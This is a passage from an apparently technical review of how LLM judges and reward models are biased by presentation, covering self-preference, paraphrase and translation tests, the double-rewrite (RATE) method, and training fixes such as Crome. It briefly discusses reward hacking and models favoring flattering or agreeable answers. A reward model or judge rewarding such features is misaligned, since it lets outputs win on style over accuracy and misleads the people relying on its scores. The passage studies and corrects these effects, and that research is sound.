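Later work supports part of the conclusion. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another. The judges favored text from their own family, which was about twice as predictable to them per token as other text. When the researchers added predictability to their regression, the same-family advantage fell by 61%, from an odds ratio of about 1.35 to 1.12, but remained significant. They describe this as an association, since predictable text may also be better.

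*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that judges found similarly predictable, as measured by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, self-preference nearly disappeared on health questions, with a ratio of 1.03 (1 means no self-preference), but remained at 1.48 on coding problems. Perplexity also cannot explain why scores changed when Chae and colleagues relabelled a selection as the judge's own, because the text stayed the same.

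A direct test of familiarity would make a text more predictable without changing its quality. Mahbub and Feng came close when they put the rival's answer into the judge's own words, which should have made it more predictable to the judge, but the judges became less likely to choose it. Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, but the result is some evidence against the idea that familiarity explains everything.

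### Translation as an extreme paraphrase

Translation changes nearly every word and, if the translator is good, keeps the claims. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. The researchers then swapped the languages of the two answers:

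preference for English = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

If a judge picked the correct answer 85% of the time when it was in English and 65% of the time when it was in Swahili, its preference for English would be 20 points. The answers would have the same content in both conditions, so their quality could not explain the gap.

Most of the judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied a lot. Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favored English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, nearly always favored the other language.

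To test whether perplexity explained the models' preferences, Zhou and colleagues measured it over the answers alone, after adapting them to each model's usual phrasing. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the language to a regression on perplexity alone improved the fit, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

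Perplexity therefore does not fully explain the preference. The size of the unexplained part is uncertain, because errors in measuring perplexity can shift some of its effect onto the language terms. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, since models often split Yoruba words into more tokens than English ones. A judge that reads Yoruba poorly may also choose the English answer because it is the only one it can check. That is still a presentation effect by the definition used here, but it comes from poor comprehension rather than a preference for certain prose.

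### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

Professional translators are expensive, so most researchers have a language model do the rewording, but models often change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty, and most models raised it more often than they lowered it. If the deciding model then prefers "the drug reduces pain" to "the drug may reduce pain", it is responding to a different claim, not just different wording.

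A second model can check the paraphrase, but it may miss a change in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one error in each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each passage had kept its meaning. In the first condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the second, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The third used the same reworded passages but told the checkers to check every claim, qualification and statement of frequency. The table shows how often the checkers wrongly approved the altered passage.

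| Checker | Only the error | Error in a reworded passage | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The checkers therefore did worst when every other sentence had changed too, which is the situation researchers use them in. DeepSeek noticed the error in one passage but approved it anyway, calling the error a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist helped a lot, although Kaliutau did not test how many good paraphrases it would reject.

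To compare facts reliably, researchers need to list the claims in each version, with their numbers and qualifications, and match them in both directions, since a paraphrase can add facts as well as lose them. A similarity score can't replace this check, because a high score doesn't rule out that a single "often" has become "always". In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded instructions for a judge averaged 0.93 on an automatic similarity measure, but the researchers also had people review them. Code is easier to check because researchers can run it. Mahbub and Feng restyled programs and discarded the 2% whose output no longer matched the original's.

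People should also rate the two versions without knowing which is the original, and answer separately whether they give the same facts and whether one is better written. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 annotators, who made 2,500 judgments on 500 synonym edits and showed no significant preference. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if the judgments were independent, but it is somewhat larger because five people rated each pair. An even split could also result from some edits helping and others hurting. Including a few pairs with planted errors like Kaliutau's would show whether raters notice a real change.

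### The paraphraser's own style

A model that rewords a text also adds features of its own style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays before and after revision. Models' revisions shifted the essays in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits, while people's revisions varied in direction. If the deciding model favors model-written prose, having a model reword the human-written option will tend to help that option. Any resulting changes in choice would then show a preference for the paraphraser's style, but the researcher could easily mistake them for general sensitivity to wording.

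Paraphrasing may also leave traces of the original style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. The patterns persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text. Two answers rewritten in a common style can therefore still differ in ways a judge could detect.

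The best protection is to use paraphrases from several models, and a few by people if the budget allows, and to report the flip rate for each. If choices flip only with one model's paraphrases, its style or mistakes are the likely cause. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that meaning degrades when models rephrase each other's output, so each paraphraser should start from the original text. Another option is to rewrite twice, so that both versions in the comparison have the same rewriter's style.

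### Flips that would have happened anyway

Judges' verdicts also vary when the same prompt is rerun. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), ten runs per prompt gave a flip rate of about 3% for one judge and 6% to 8% for another. A paraphrase flip rate therefore means little without a repeat-run flip rate from the same judge on the same pairs, with the answers in the same order. The order matters because swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

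Suppose a judge compares 400 pairs of product listings. It sees the original listings twice and then a version with one listing reworded:

| | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changed on the repeat run | 32 | 8% |
| Choice changed after the paraphrase | 72 | 18% |
| Difference | 40 | 10 points |

Reporting that "paraphrasing changed 18% of choices" would make the effect look nearly twice as large as it is. The effect is the 10-point difference, which Lukassen and colleagues call the excess. They call it a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 points, to avoid overstating an effect that is statistically significant but tiny.

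The interval depends on how many pairs flipped both times. If 12 did, then 60 flipped only after the paraphrase and 20 only on the repeat run. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.2 points, and the interval runs from 5.7 to 14.3, which narrowly passes their test. Flip rates in résumé screening also need the repeat-run rate subtracted.

The excess can understate the effect of wording, because a random flip sometimes cancels a real one. Let *r* be the repeat-run flip rate and *s* the share of pairs in which the paraphrase really changes the judge's usual choice. If random flips are equally likely for every pair:

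paraphrase flip rate = *r* + *s*(1 − 2*r*)

In the example, 0.18 = 0.08 + 0.84*s*, so *s* is about 12%. A noisier judge with *r* = 40% and the same *s* would have an excess of only 2.4 points, so it would look almost unaffected by wording.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran into this problem when they reworded the instructions given to 25 judges. They did not interpret the difference for any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Running a noisy judge more times and comparing majority verdicts instead of single ones can make it usable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority verdict needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

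## Rewriting one attribute at a time

A paraphrase test can show that wording affects a model's choices, but not which feature is responsible. A researcher can test a single feature with a *counterfactual rewrite*, a version of a text meant to differ from the original in only one attribute, such as length or tone. If a decider prefers the warmly worded kettle listing to a version with the same facts, length and layout but a neutral tone, the tone caused the preference.

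Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting and tell it to change only one attribute, but it often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change, and often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite. When they had it rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, the result asked about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o probably corrected the typos because a language model writes a new text from beginning to end instead of editing the old one in place, and its most probable wording is clean, standard prose.

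*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to correct the verdicts of LLM judges, distinguishes two kinds of rewriting error. If a rewrite changes the content that the judge is supposed to evaluate, the measured effect is partly substantive. If it changes a feature of style other than the intended one, the result is still a presentation effect, but the researcher attributes it to the wrong feature.

Even a very small edit can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the attribute being edited. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%. The similar rates suggest that the model was reacting to almost any change in the text, not to gender in particular. Yang and colleagues therefore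 recommend comparing each attribute edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When they rechecked an earlier study of gender and style in medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same comparison still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

### Rewriting twice

A paraphrase baseline shows whether an attribute matters more than ordinary rewording. To estimate the size of the attribute's effect, Reber and colleagues had the model rewrite every text twice.

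They studied reward models. Let R(y) be the score of a text y, and let W equal 1 if the text has the attribute, for example if it is long, and 0 if it does not. Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one text that are identical except for the attribute. These are potential outcomes, since a real text exists in only one of the two versions. The *average treatment effect* is the average difference in score between them:

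ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

The same average can cover only the texts that already have the attribute (the effect on the treated, or ATT) or only those that lack it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). For length, the ATT is what long answers gain by being long, and the ATU is what short answers would gain by being longer. The two can differ a lot, since a one-line answer might benefit greatly from another paragraph while a two-page answer might lose nothing by being shortened.

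The naive estimator is the average score of texts that have the attribute minus the average score of texts that lack it. Like a regression on leaderboard data, it mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of everything that tends to accompany the attribute. If the negative film reviews in a collection also have more typos, the naive estimate for sentiment includes the effect of typos.

The other two estimators compare versions of the same text. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that lacks it:

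| Original text | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) |
| Lacks the attribute | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The full procedure, which Reber and colleagues also call RATE, is:

1. Label each text as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have a language model rewrite each text to the opposite state and change nothing else.
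3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original state.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over the texts that originally had the attribute to get the ATT, and over the others to get the ATU.
6. Average the ATT and the ATU, weighted by the number of texts in each group, to get the ATE.

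The calculation doesn't use the original text's score. Producing both rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews with GPT-4o cost only about $60.

One of the paper's examples shows why the second rewrite helps. The attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. The researchers deliberately added typos to the example review, which begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

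| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalized vowels. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. GPT-4o had corrected the typos in the first rewrite, so neither text in the second comparison had typos.

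In another review, the opening "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. Either rewrite should be rejected if checked against the original, because a fact has changed. But both rewrites contain the same mistake, so it does not distort the comparison between them. They scored −5.2 and −5.1. The double rewrite method requires the two rewrites to match each other, even if neither quite matches the original.

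### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimates are right on average, and that their error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of texts, if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter's off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It need not make the same mistakes every time, but it must be equally likely to make them when adding the attribute and when removing it. The second is that these changes add to the score without interacting with the attribute:

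R = A(attribute and fixed features) + B(features the rewriter may change)

In the main step of the proof, if the version with the attribute has off-target features ξ₁ and the version without it has ξ₀, their scores differ by A(1) − A(0) + B(ξ₁) − B(ξ₀). By the first assumption, B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₀) have the same average, so over many texts they cancel and leave A(1) − A(0). By the second assumption, this is also the effect of the attribute in the original text.

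A sample in the paper's appendix shows how the first assumption can fail. The attribute was helpfulness, and the original text, a summary of a conversation about treatments for anxiety, scored 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking", scored 0.047. When the researchers asked for a helpful version of that, GPT-4o instead asked the user for more details, which scored 0.040. The single rewrite gives an effect of 0.117 and the double rewrite gives −0.007. The double rewrite's estimate is much less accurate here because the first rewrite deleted information that the second could not restore.

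The second assumption can fail. Suppose a reward model gives cheerful texts 1 extra point when the prose is rough and 3 when it is polished, and that all the original texts are rough and all the rewrites are polished. The double rewrite then gives an effect of 3, which is correct for cheerfulness in polished prose, but the researcher wanted the effect in the original texts, which is 1.

The theorem gives conditions under which the method works. Reber and colleagues say its purpose is only to show that such conditions exist. The theorem can't show that they hold for a particular attribute and rewriter.

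### Tests with a known answer

To test the method, Reber and colleagues built cases in which they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first, which is the source of the vowel example, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

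The second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a small model that estimates how positive a review is. Review length should hardly affect its output. The researchers selected about 9,000 reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. Over these steps, the naive estimate changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

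A third test used helpfulness, which a reward model ought to value, so the true effect was probably not zero. The researchers made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex as well. The naive estimate rose with this correlation, while both rewrite estimates stayed roughly constant, with the double-rewrite estimate varying less.

These results are good evidence against the naive estimator, but weaker evidence that the double rewrite works for any attribute, because the typo test suits it unusually well. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever direction it rewrites in, as the first assumption requires. The other two tests used length and helpfulness, and removing either can destroy information. But lost details should hardly affect a sentiment classifier, and nobody knew the true size of the effect in the helpfulness test, so a stable estimate could still be wrong.

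### Length in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several of the top reward models on a public leaderboard. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. One model had been designed to correct several biases in another, including its apparent preference for long answers. By the double-rewrite estimate, it improved less than the naive estimate suggested and may have started to penalize complexity.

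The appendix shows eight randomly chosen answers from the length experiment. One is an informal reply about the history of shooting games that starts without a capital letter. It scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and its shortened rewrite of that version scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version gives a length benefit of 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007. Most of the improvement came from a change that remained after GPT-4o shortened the answer, probably the tidier prose.

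The other seven answers give similar results on average. The single rewrite favors the longer version in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. The double rewrite favors the longer version in five cases and the shorter version in three, with an average difference of 0.002 in favor of the longer version. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how a general preference for GPT-4o's prose can look like a preference for length.

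The estimate from rewriting may be smaller partly because the rewrites change length less. The naive method compares naturally long answers with naturally short ones, which may differ by hundreds of words, while a model told to make an answer "longer" may add only a sentence or two. If so, it would be fairer to compare the effects per hundred words.

Lengthening also tends to add facts, while shortening removes them, so the first assumption is doubtful for this attribute. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. If a reward model gives higher scores for such details, the double rewrite will overstate the effect of length.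 A small estimate is therefore more convincing evidence against a strong length preference, provided the rewrites were much longer.

### Why it can't measure authorship

The double rewrite seems like a natural way to improve the experiments with human-written and model-written product descriptions, because the rewriting there may have changed the facts as well as the style.

This method can't measure the effect of human authorship when a model does the rewriting, because both of the texts being compared are then model-written. Suppose the attribute is "written by a model". The first rewrite turns a human seller's listing into a model-written one. The second should turn that into a human-written one, but a model can only imitate a person's style. The comparison is then between a model's ordinary prose and its imitation of human prose.

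Having a person do the second rewrite doesn't solve the problem. Each version would then reflect only its own writer's habits, so the off-target changes would depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first assumption. To study authorship, researchers still have to compare texts by different writers and check the facts directly.

The method could still help explain why models prefer model-written listings. A researcher could have a model remove the promotional tone from these listings and then restore it, to see how much the tone contributes to the preference. The result would apply only to model-written prose, since the same tone might have a different effect in a person's listing. Using GPT-4o as both the rewriter and the judge would even help in this comparison, because it would have written both versions and couldn't favor one merely for being its own.

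### From scores to choices

Reber and colleagues state that their results extend easily to models that compare two texts, but all their experiments use scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to choices as well as scores. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness), they had GPT-4o answer about 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Three LLM judges chose between the two rewrites. For four reward models, the researchers counted how often the version with the feature scored higher. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human preference.

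Counting the pairs in which a feature raises the score ignores the size of the effect. If a feature raises the score by 0.1 in 60% of pairs and lowers it by 0.5 in the other 40%, it raises the score in most pairs but lowers it by 0.14 on average. For a reward model used in training, the average may matter more. For a shopping assistant that has to pick one kettle, the share of pairs in which the feature raises the score is closer to what the seller cares about.

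Errors that average out in scores don't average out in choices either. If a feature always adds exactly 1 point, the version with the feature always wins when there is no noise. If off-target changes add normally distributed noise to the difference between the two rewrites, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, the average score difference is still 1, but the version with the feature wins only 69% of the time. Imperfect rewriting therefore tends to push choice results toward 50%, even when both assumptions of the theorem hold.

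A side-by-side choice also reintroduces order effects, so each pair should appear in both orders. And it measures something slightly different from a presentation effect, which is defined by comparing each description with the same rival. To follow the definition, a researcher would compare each rewrite with the same third text and see how their win rates differ.

The rival has to be reasonably close in appeal, because the same effect changes the win rate much less when one option is far ahead. When the rival is human-written and the decider prefers model-written prose, both rewrites may win almost every time, and the feature will seem to have no effect. Having the same model rewrite the rival would reduce this problem, as would recording the decider's probabilities. Yang and colleagues point out that a fall in probability from 95% to 85% is a real change that a flip rate misses, because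 the choice stays the same.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. LLM judges chose the version that agreed more with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Averaged over all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

As in the product experiments, the gap between models and people reflects the preferences of both. The reward models chose longer versions about 10 points more often than an even split, and people chose them about 16 points less often, so most of the gap comes from people's dislike of longer texts. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. The models showed almost no preference about jargon, so this disagreement comes from people's clear dislike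 of it. Whether the models are biased here depends on whether they should dislike jargon too.

Some of these features involve substance as well as presentation. The instruction for adding vagueness is to cover a broader range of points without much detail, and the one for removing it is to give more depth on a single point. The two versions therefore make different claims, and a judge might reasonably prefer either. The 89.5% figure for list structure may be unreliable because the appendix gives the instruction for removing agreeable language in place of the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, the "unstructured" answers may still have been lists.

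### Adding and removing a behavior

In all of these experiments, a researcher has to choose the attribute in advance, so they can't find a preference that nobody thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the attributes. Given two answers to the same question with different reward scores, the model suggests specific behaviors that might explain the difference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

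He et al. test each suggested behavior with two edits. The ADD edit puts the behavior into the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score. The REMOVE edit takes it out of the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. During training, suggestions that pass both tests serve as good examples and the rest serve as bad ones, so the explainer learns from the reward model's scores.

Each edit is a single rewrite, so it includes whatever else the rewriter changed. Requiring both edits to succeed gives some protection against this. Suppose a behavior is worth *e* points and any rewrite improves a text by *c* points. ADD then changes the score by *e* + *c*, and REMOVE changes it by −*e* + *c*. If *c* is 0.5, a behavior worth 0.2 passes the ADD test because the score rises by 0.7, but it fails the REMOVE test because the score rises by 0.3 when it should fall. Only behaviors worth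 more than *c* pass both.

To keep the edits small, another model first reads the two answers separately. It checks whether the behavior is clear in the higher-scoring answer and weak or absent in the lower-scoring one, and copies out the words that show it. The researchers discard suggestions that fail this check. For the rest, they give the rewriter the copied words as a guide to what to edit and tell it to leave everything else alone, including any errors.

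He and colleagues tested the quality of these edits on 50 pairs of answers. Two language models scored each edit from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and preserving the rest:

| Method | Judge | ADD | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Guided by evidence | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Direct instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Guided by evidence | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

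The guidance made little difference to adding a behavior but noticeably helped with removing one, presumably because the rewriter then has to find the right words to delete. GPT-5-mini scored edits it had written itself, though the other judge largely agreed with it. Both judges may have missed small changes of meaning, as Kaliutau's checkers often did in reworded passages. Local edits reduce that risk by leaving the surrounding text unchanged.

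The paper's examples show that even highly rated methods can mix presentation with substance. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the suggested behavior was to answer directly before giving background. The REMOVE edit moved "cannot fly" from the start of a good answer to the end, and the score fell by 1.3 points. This is close to a pure presentation effect, since the answer still said the same thing. The ADD edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a confused answer that had described cattle as having wings, and the score rose by 2.7 points. At least part of that gain must come from the answer being clearer about the truth.

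In another example, the behavior being tested was asking which kind of wave the user meant. The ADD edit replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with this one, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Removing a similar request from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points. Deleting the moon question may explain much of the difference.

On one widely used reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 21.1% of those from an older method that uses a fixed list of attributes. The tests count only the direction of a score change, not its size. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two edits were independent, a quarter of useless suggestions would pass both tests by chance. By this standard, the older method did no better than chance. The trained explainer did clearly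 better, but more than half of its suggestions still failed.

### Training on rewritten pairs

Rewrites can also change what a reward model prefers. He and colleagues ran their explainer on another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six suspicious preferences, including ones for padding, formal wording and repeating the user's details. They then took ordinary training pairs, each with an answer people had preferred and one they had rejected, and added one of these features to the rejected answer. Training on the new pairs should teach the model not to score an answer higher for having that feature.

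The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test in which one answer is written to exploit such preferences. To check that the benefit did not come only from extra training, the researchers trained another copy of each model on the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
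| Skywork V2 (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

For the first two models, ordinary extra training accounted for more than half of the improvement. The rewritten pairs had a clearer advantage for these models on a second test of bias. Skywork V2 hardly benefited on either test.

This kind of training may teach the reward model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it, because the feature appears only in losing answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models in nearly the same way and saw signs of this. Disagreement with people fell for jargon and vagueness but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure, where the models had matched people's preferences quite well before the training. With only about 100 test pairs for each feature, that rise could be due to chance.

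Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take a different approach, called Crome, which does not need a list of suspicious features. Instead, a language model lists the attributes that should matter for each question, such as accuracy or completeness. The paper calls these *causal* attributes and everything else, such as length and formatting, *spurious*. The model then makes two kinds of training pair:

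- In a causal pair, it rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one causal attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- In a neutral pair, it keeps two existing answers but replaces the question with an unrelated one, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

In one neutral pair, for example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Neither is any use, so whichever is longer or better formatted should gain nothing from it. If Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores and σ is the function that turns a difference into a Bradley–Terry probability, the penalty for a neutral pair is:

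−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest when Δ is zero, so the training discourages a preference in either direction and doesn't risk teaching the model to dislike long answers.

The neutral pairs also help with off-target changes. When a rewriter makes an answer more accurate, it often makes it longer too, and the causal pair alone might teach the reward model to score longer answers higher. A neutral pair can put the same two answers under an unrelated question, where they still differ in length but are labeled as equal. Srivastava and colleagues prefer this to using paraphrases as neutral pairs, because a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, whereas changing the question requires no rewriting.

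A reward model could learn to give both answers the same low score because they are off-topic, while still rewarding length whenever an answer is relevant. The training pairs can't rule this out, so tests with relevant answers are needed to show whether the method works.

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the best version trained with Crome was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also mixes answers from different questions. The largest gain over RRM was in safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%. But on the "Chat-Hard" questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons.

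Robustness to rewording is more relevant here. reWordBench applies 23 changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of them, with an average gain of up to 9.1 points, although it had never trained on these changes. This is good evidence that the neutral pairs do more than teach the model to recognize irrelevant answers. But Crome's accuracy was still 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, only slightly better than RRM's 21.5% drop. Much of Crome's advantage on reworded answers therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

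Srivastava and colleagues also tried other neutral pairs, including some in which a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one but kept much of the original style. These rewritten pairs gave the best results on reWordBench, while pairs with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Training on causal pairs alone gave worse results than every version with neutral pairs, so learning what matters was not enough to make the models ignore everything else.

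Crome still relies on a language model to identify which attributes matter and to judge which rewrite is better. If that model mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, a reward model trained on its causal pairs will learn the same mistake. Replacing the original rewriter, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the smaller Gemma 3 27B reduced the gain over RRM on RewardBench from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

Some causal attributes can be judged without a language model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests reward models by changing only the final answer to a mathematics problem from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Nothing else changes, including typos and tone, and anyone can check which version is correct. However, the working no longer leads to the stated answer, so a reward model might respond to the contradiction as well as to the error.

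## Checking preferences against correct answers

Rewriting experiments can show that style affects a judge's choices. In ordinary use, though, the answers a judge compares also differ in quality, so the one it favors may be better. To check, researchers need an *oracle label*, an outside verdict on which option is better. This label can come from an answer key, a program test, people or other models.

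The lack of correct answers to check preferences against weakened some influential experiments from 2024, in which Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarized news articles. Each model saw pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model. The researchers measured self-preference by asking the model which summary was better, and self-recognition by asking which one it had written. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and found that the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them.

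This suggested that recognition might cause the preference. But Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues point out in *Play Favorites* (2025) that when a judge scores its own texts higher than other texts, the difference may reflect better quality rather than bias.

### Mathematics, facts and code

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and small programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each model judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

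The most informative pairs contain exactly one correct answer. When the judge picks its own answer, the choice is *legitimate self-preference* if that answer is correct and harmful self-preference if it is wrong. Mahbub and Feng later measured the harmful kind in reading comprehension.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. They also picked their own answers more often, and the answers they picked were usually correct. When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Weaker models made this mistake less often.

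The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a strong judge answers correctly in 95 of 100 pairs and its rival answers correctly in the other 5. If the judge picks its own answer in 94 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, then 94 of its 98 votes for itself are legitimate, or 96%. Its harmful rate is 4 of the 5 pairs it answered incorrectly, or 80%. Such a judge makes few errors overall but rarely catches its own mistakes.

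The harmful rate still doesn't establish favoritism, because here too a judge may be repeating its own mistake. A strong model also tends to fail only on hard problems, where it is least able to check another model's answer.

### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues first divide the apparent bias into two kinds of error. Let A be the share of pairs in which the oracle prefers the judge's own answer. Let L be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those pairs, and I the same average in the pairs where its answer is worse. Then:

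self-preference = A · L + (1 − A) · I

bias = self-preference − A = (1 − A) · I − A · (1 − L)

The first term of the bias is *unearned credit*, the votes the judge gives to its own answers when they are worse. The second is *unrecognized merit*, the votes it withholds from its own answers when they are better.

Suppose that the judge's own answer is better in 60% of pairs, and that the judge picks its own answer 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. It then wrongly picks its own answer in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs (unearned credit) and wrongly rejects it in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% (unrecognized merit). Its bias is the difference, 10 percentage points, so it picks its own answer in 70% of pairs instead of 60%.

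The two errors partly cancel, so a judge with a small bias can still make many of both. If this judge supported its own better answers only 73% of the time, its bias would be about zero, but it would be less accurate.

A judge that guesses at random, regardless of who wrote the answers, can also look biased. With L and I both at 0.5, the bias is 0.5 − A. A weak model whose answers are better in 30% of pairs would appear to favor itself by 20 points, and a strong one whose answers are better in 70% would appear to disfavor itself by the same amount.

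### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

To separate self-preference from poor judging, Roytburg and colleagues measure how the same judge treats another model's worse answer:

1. Take the pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer.
2. For each pair, find a third model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference answer.
3. Have the judge compare this substitute with the reference answer, in both orders.
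4. Subtract the judge's support for the substitute from its support for its own answer. If there are several substitutes, use their average.
5. Test whether the average difference is above zero.

In the example, the judge supported its own worse answers with probability 0.40. If it supports the substitutes with probability 0.35, the difference of 0.05 is due to the answers being its own. Another model's worse answers would also have received 0.14 of the 0.16 in unearned credit.

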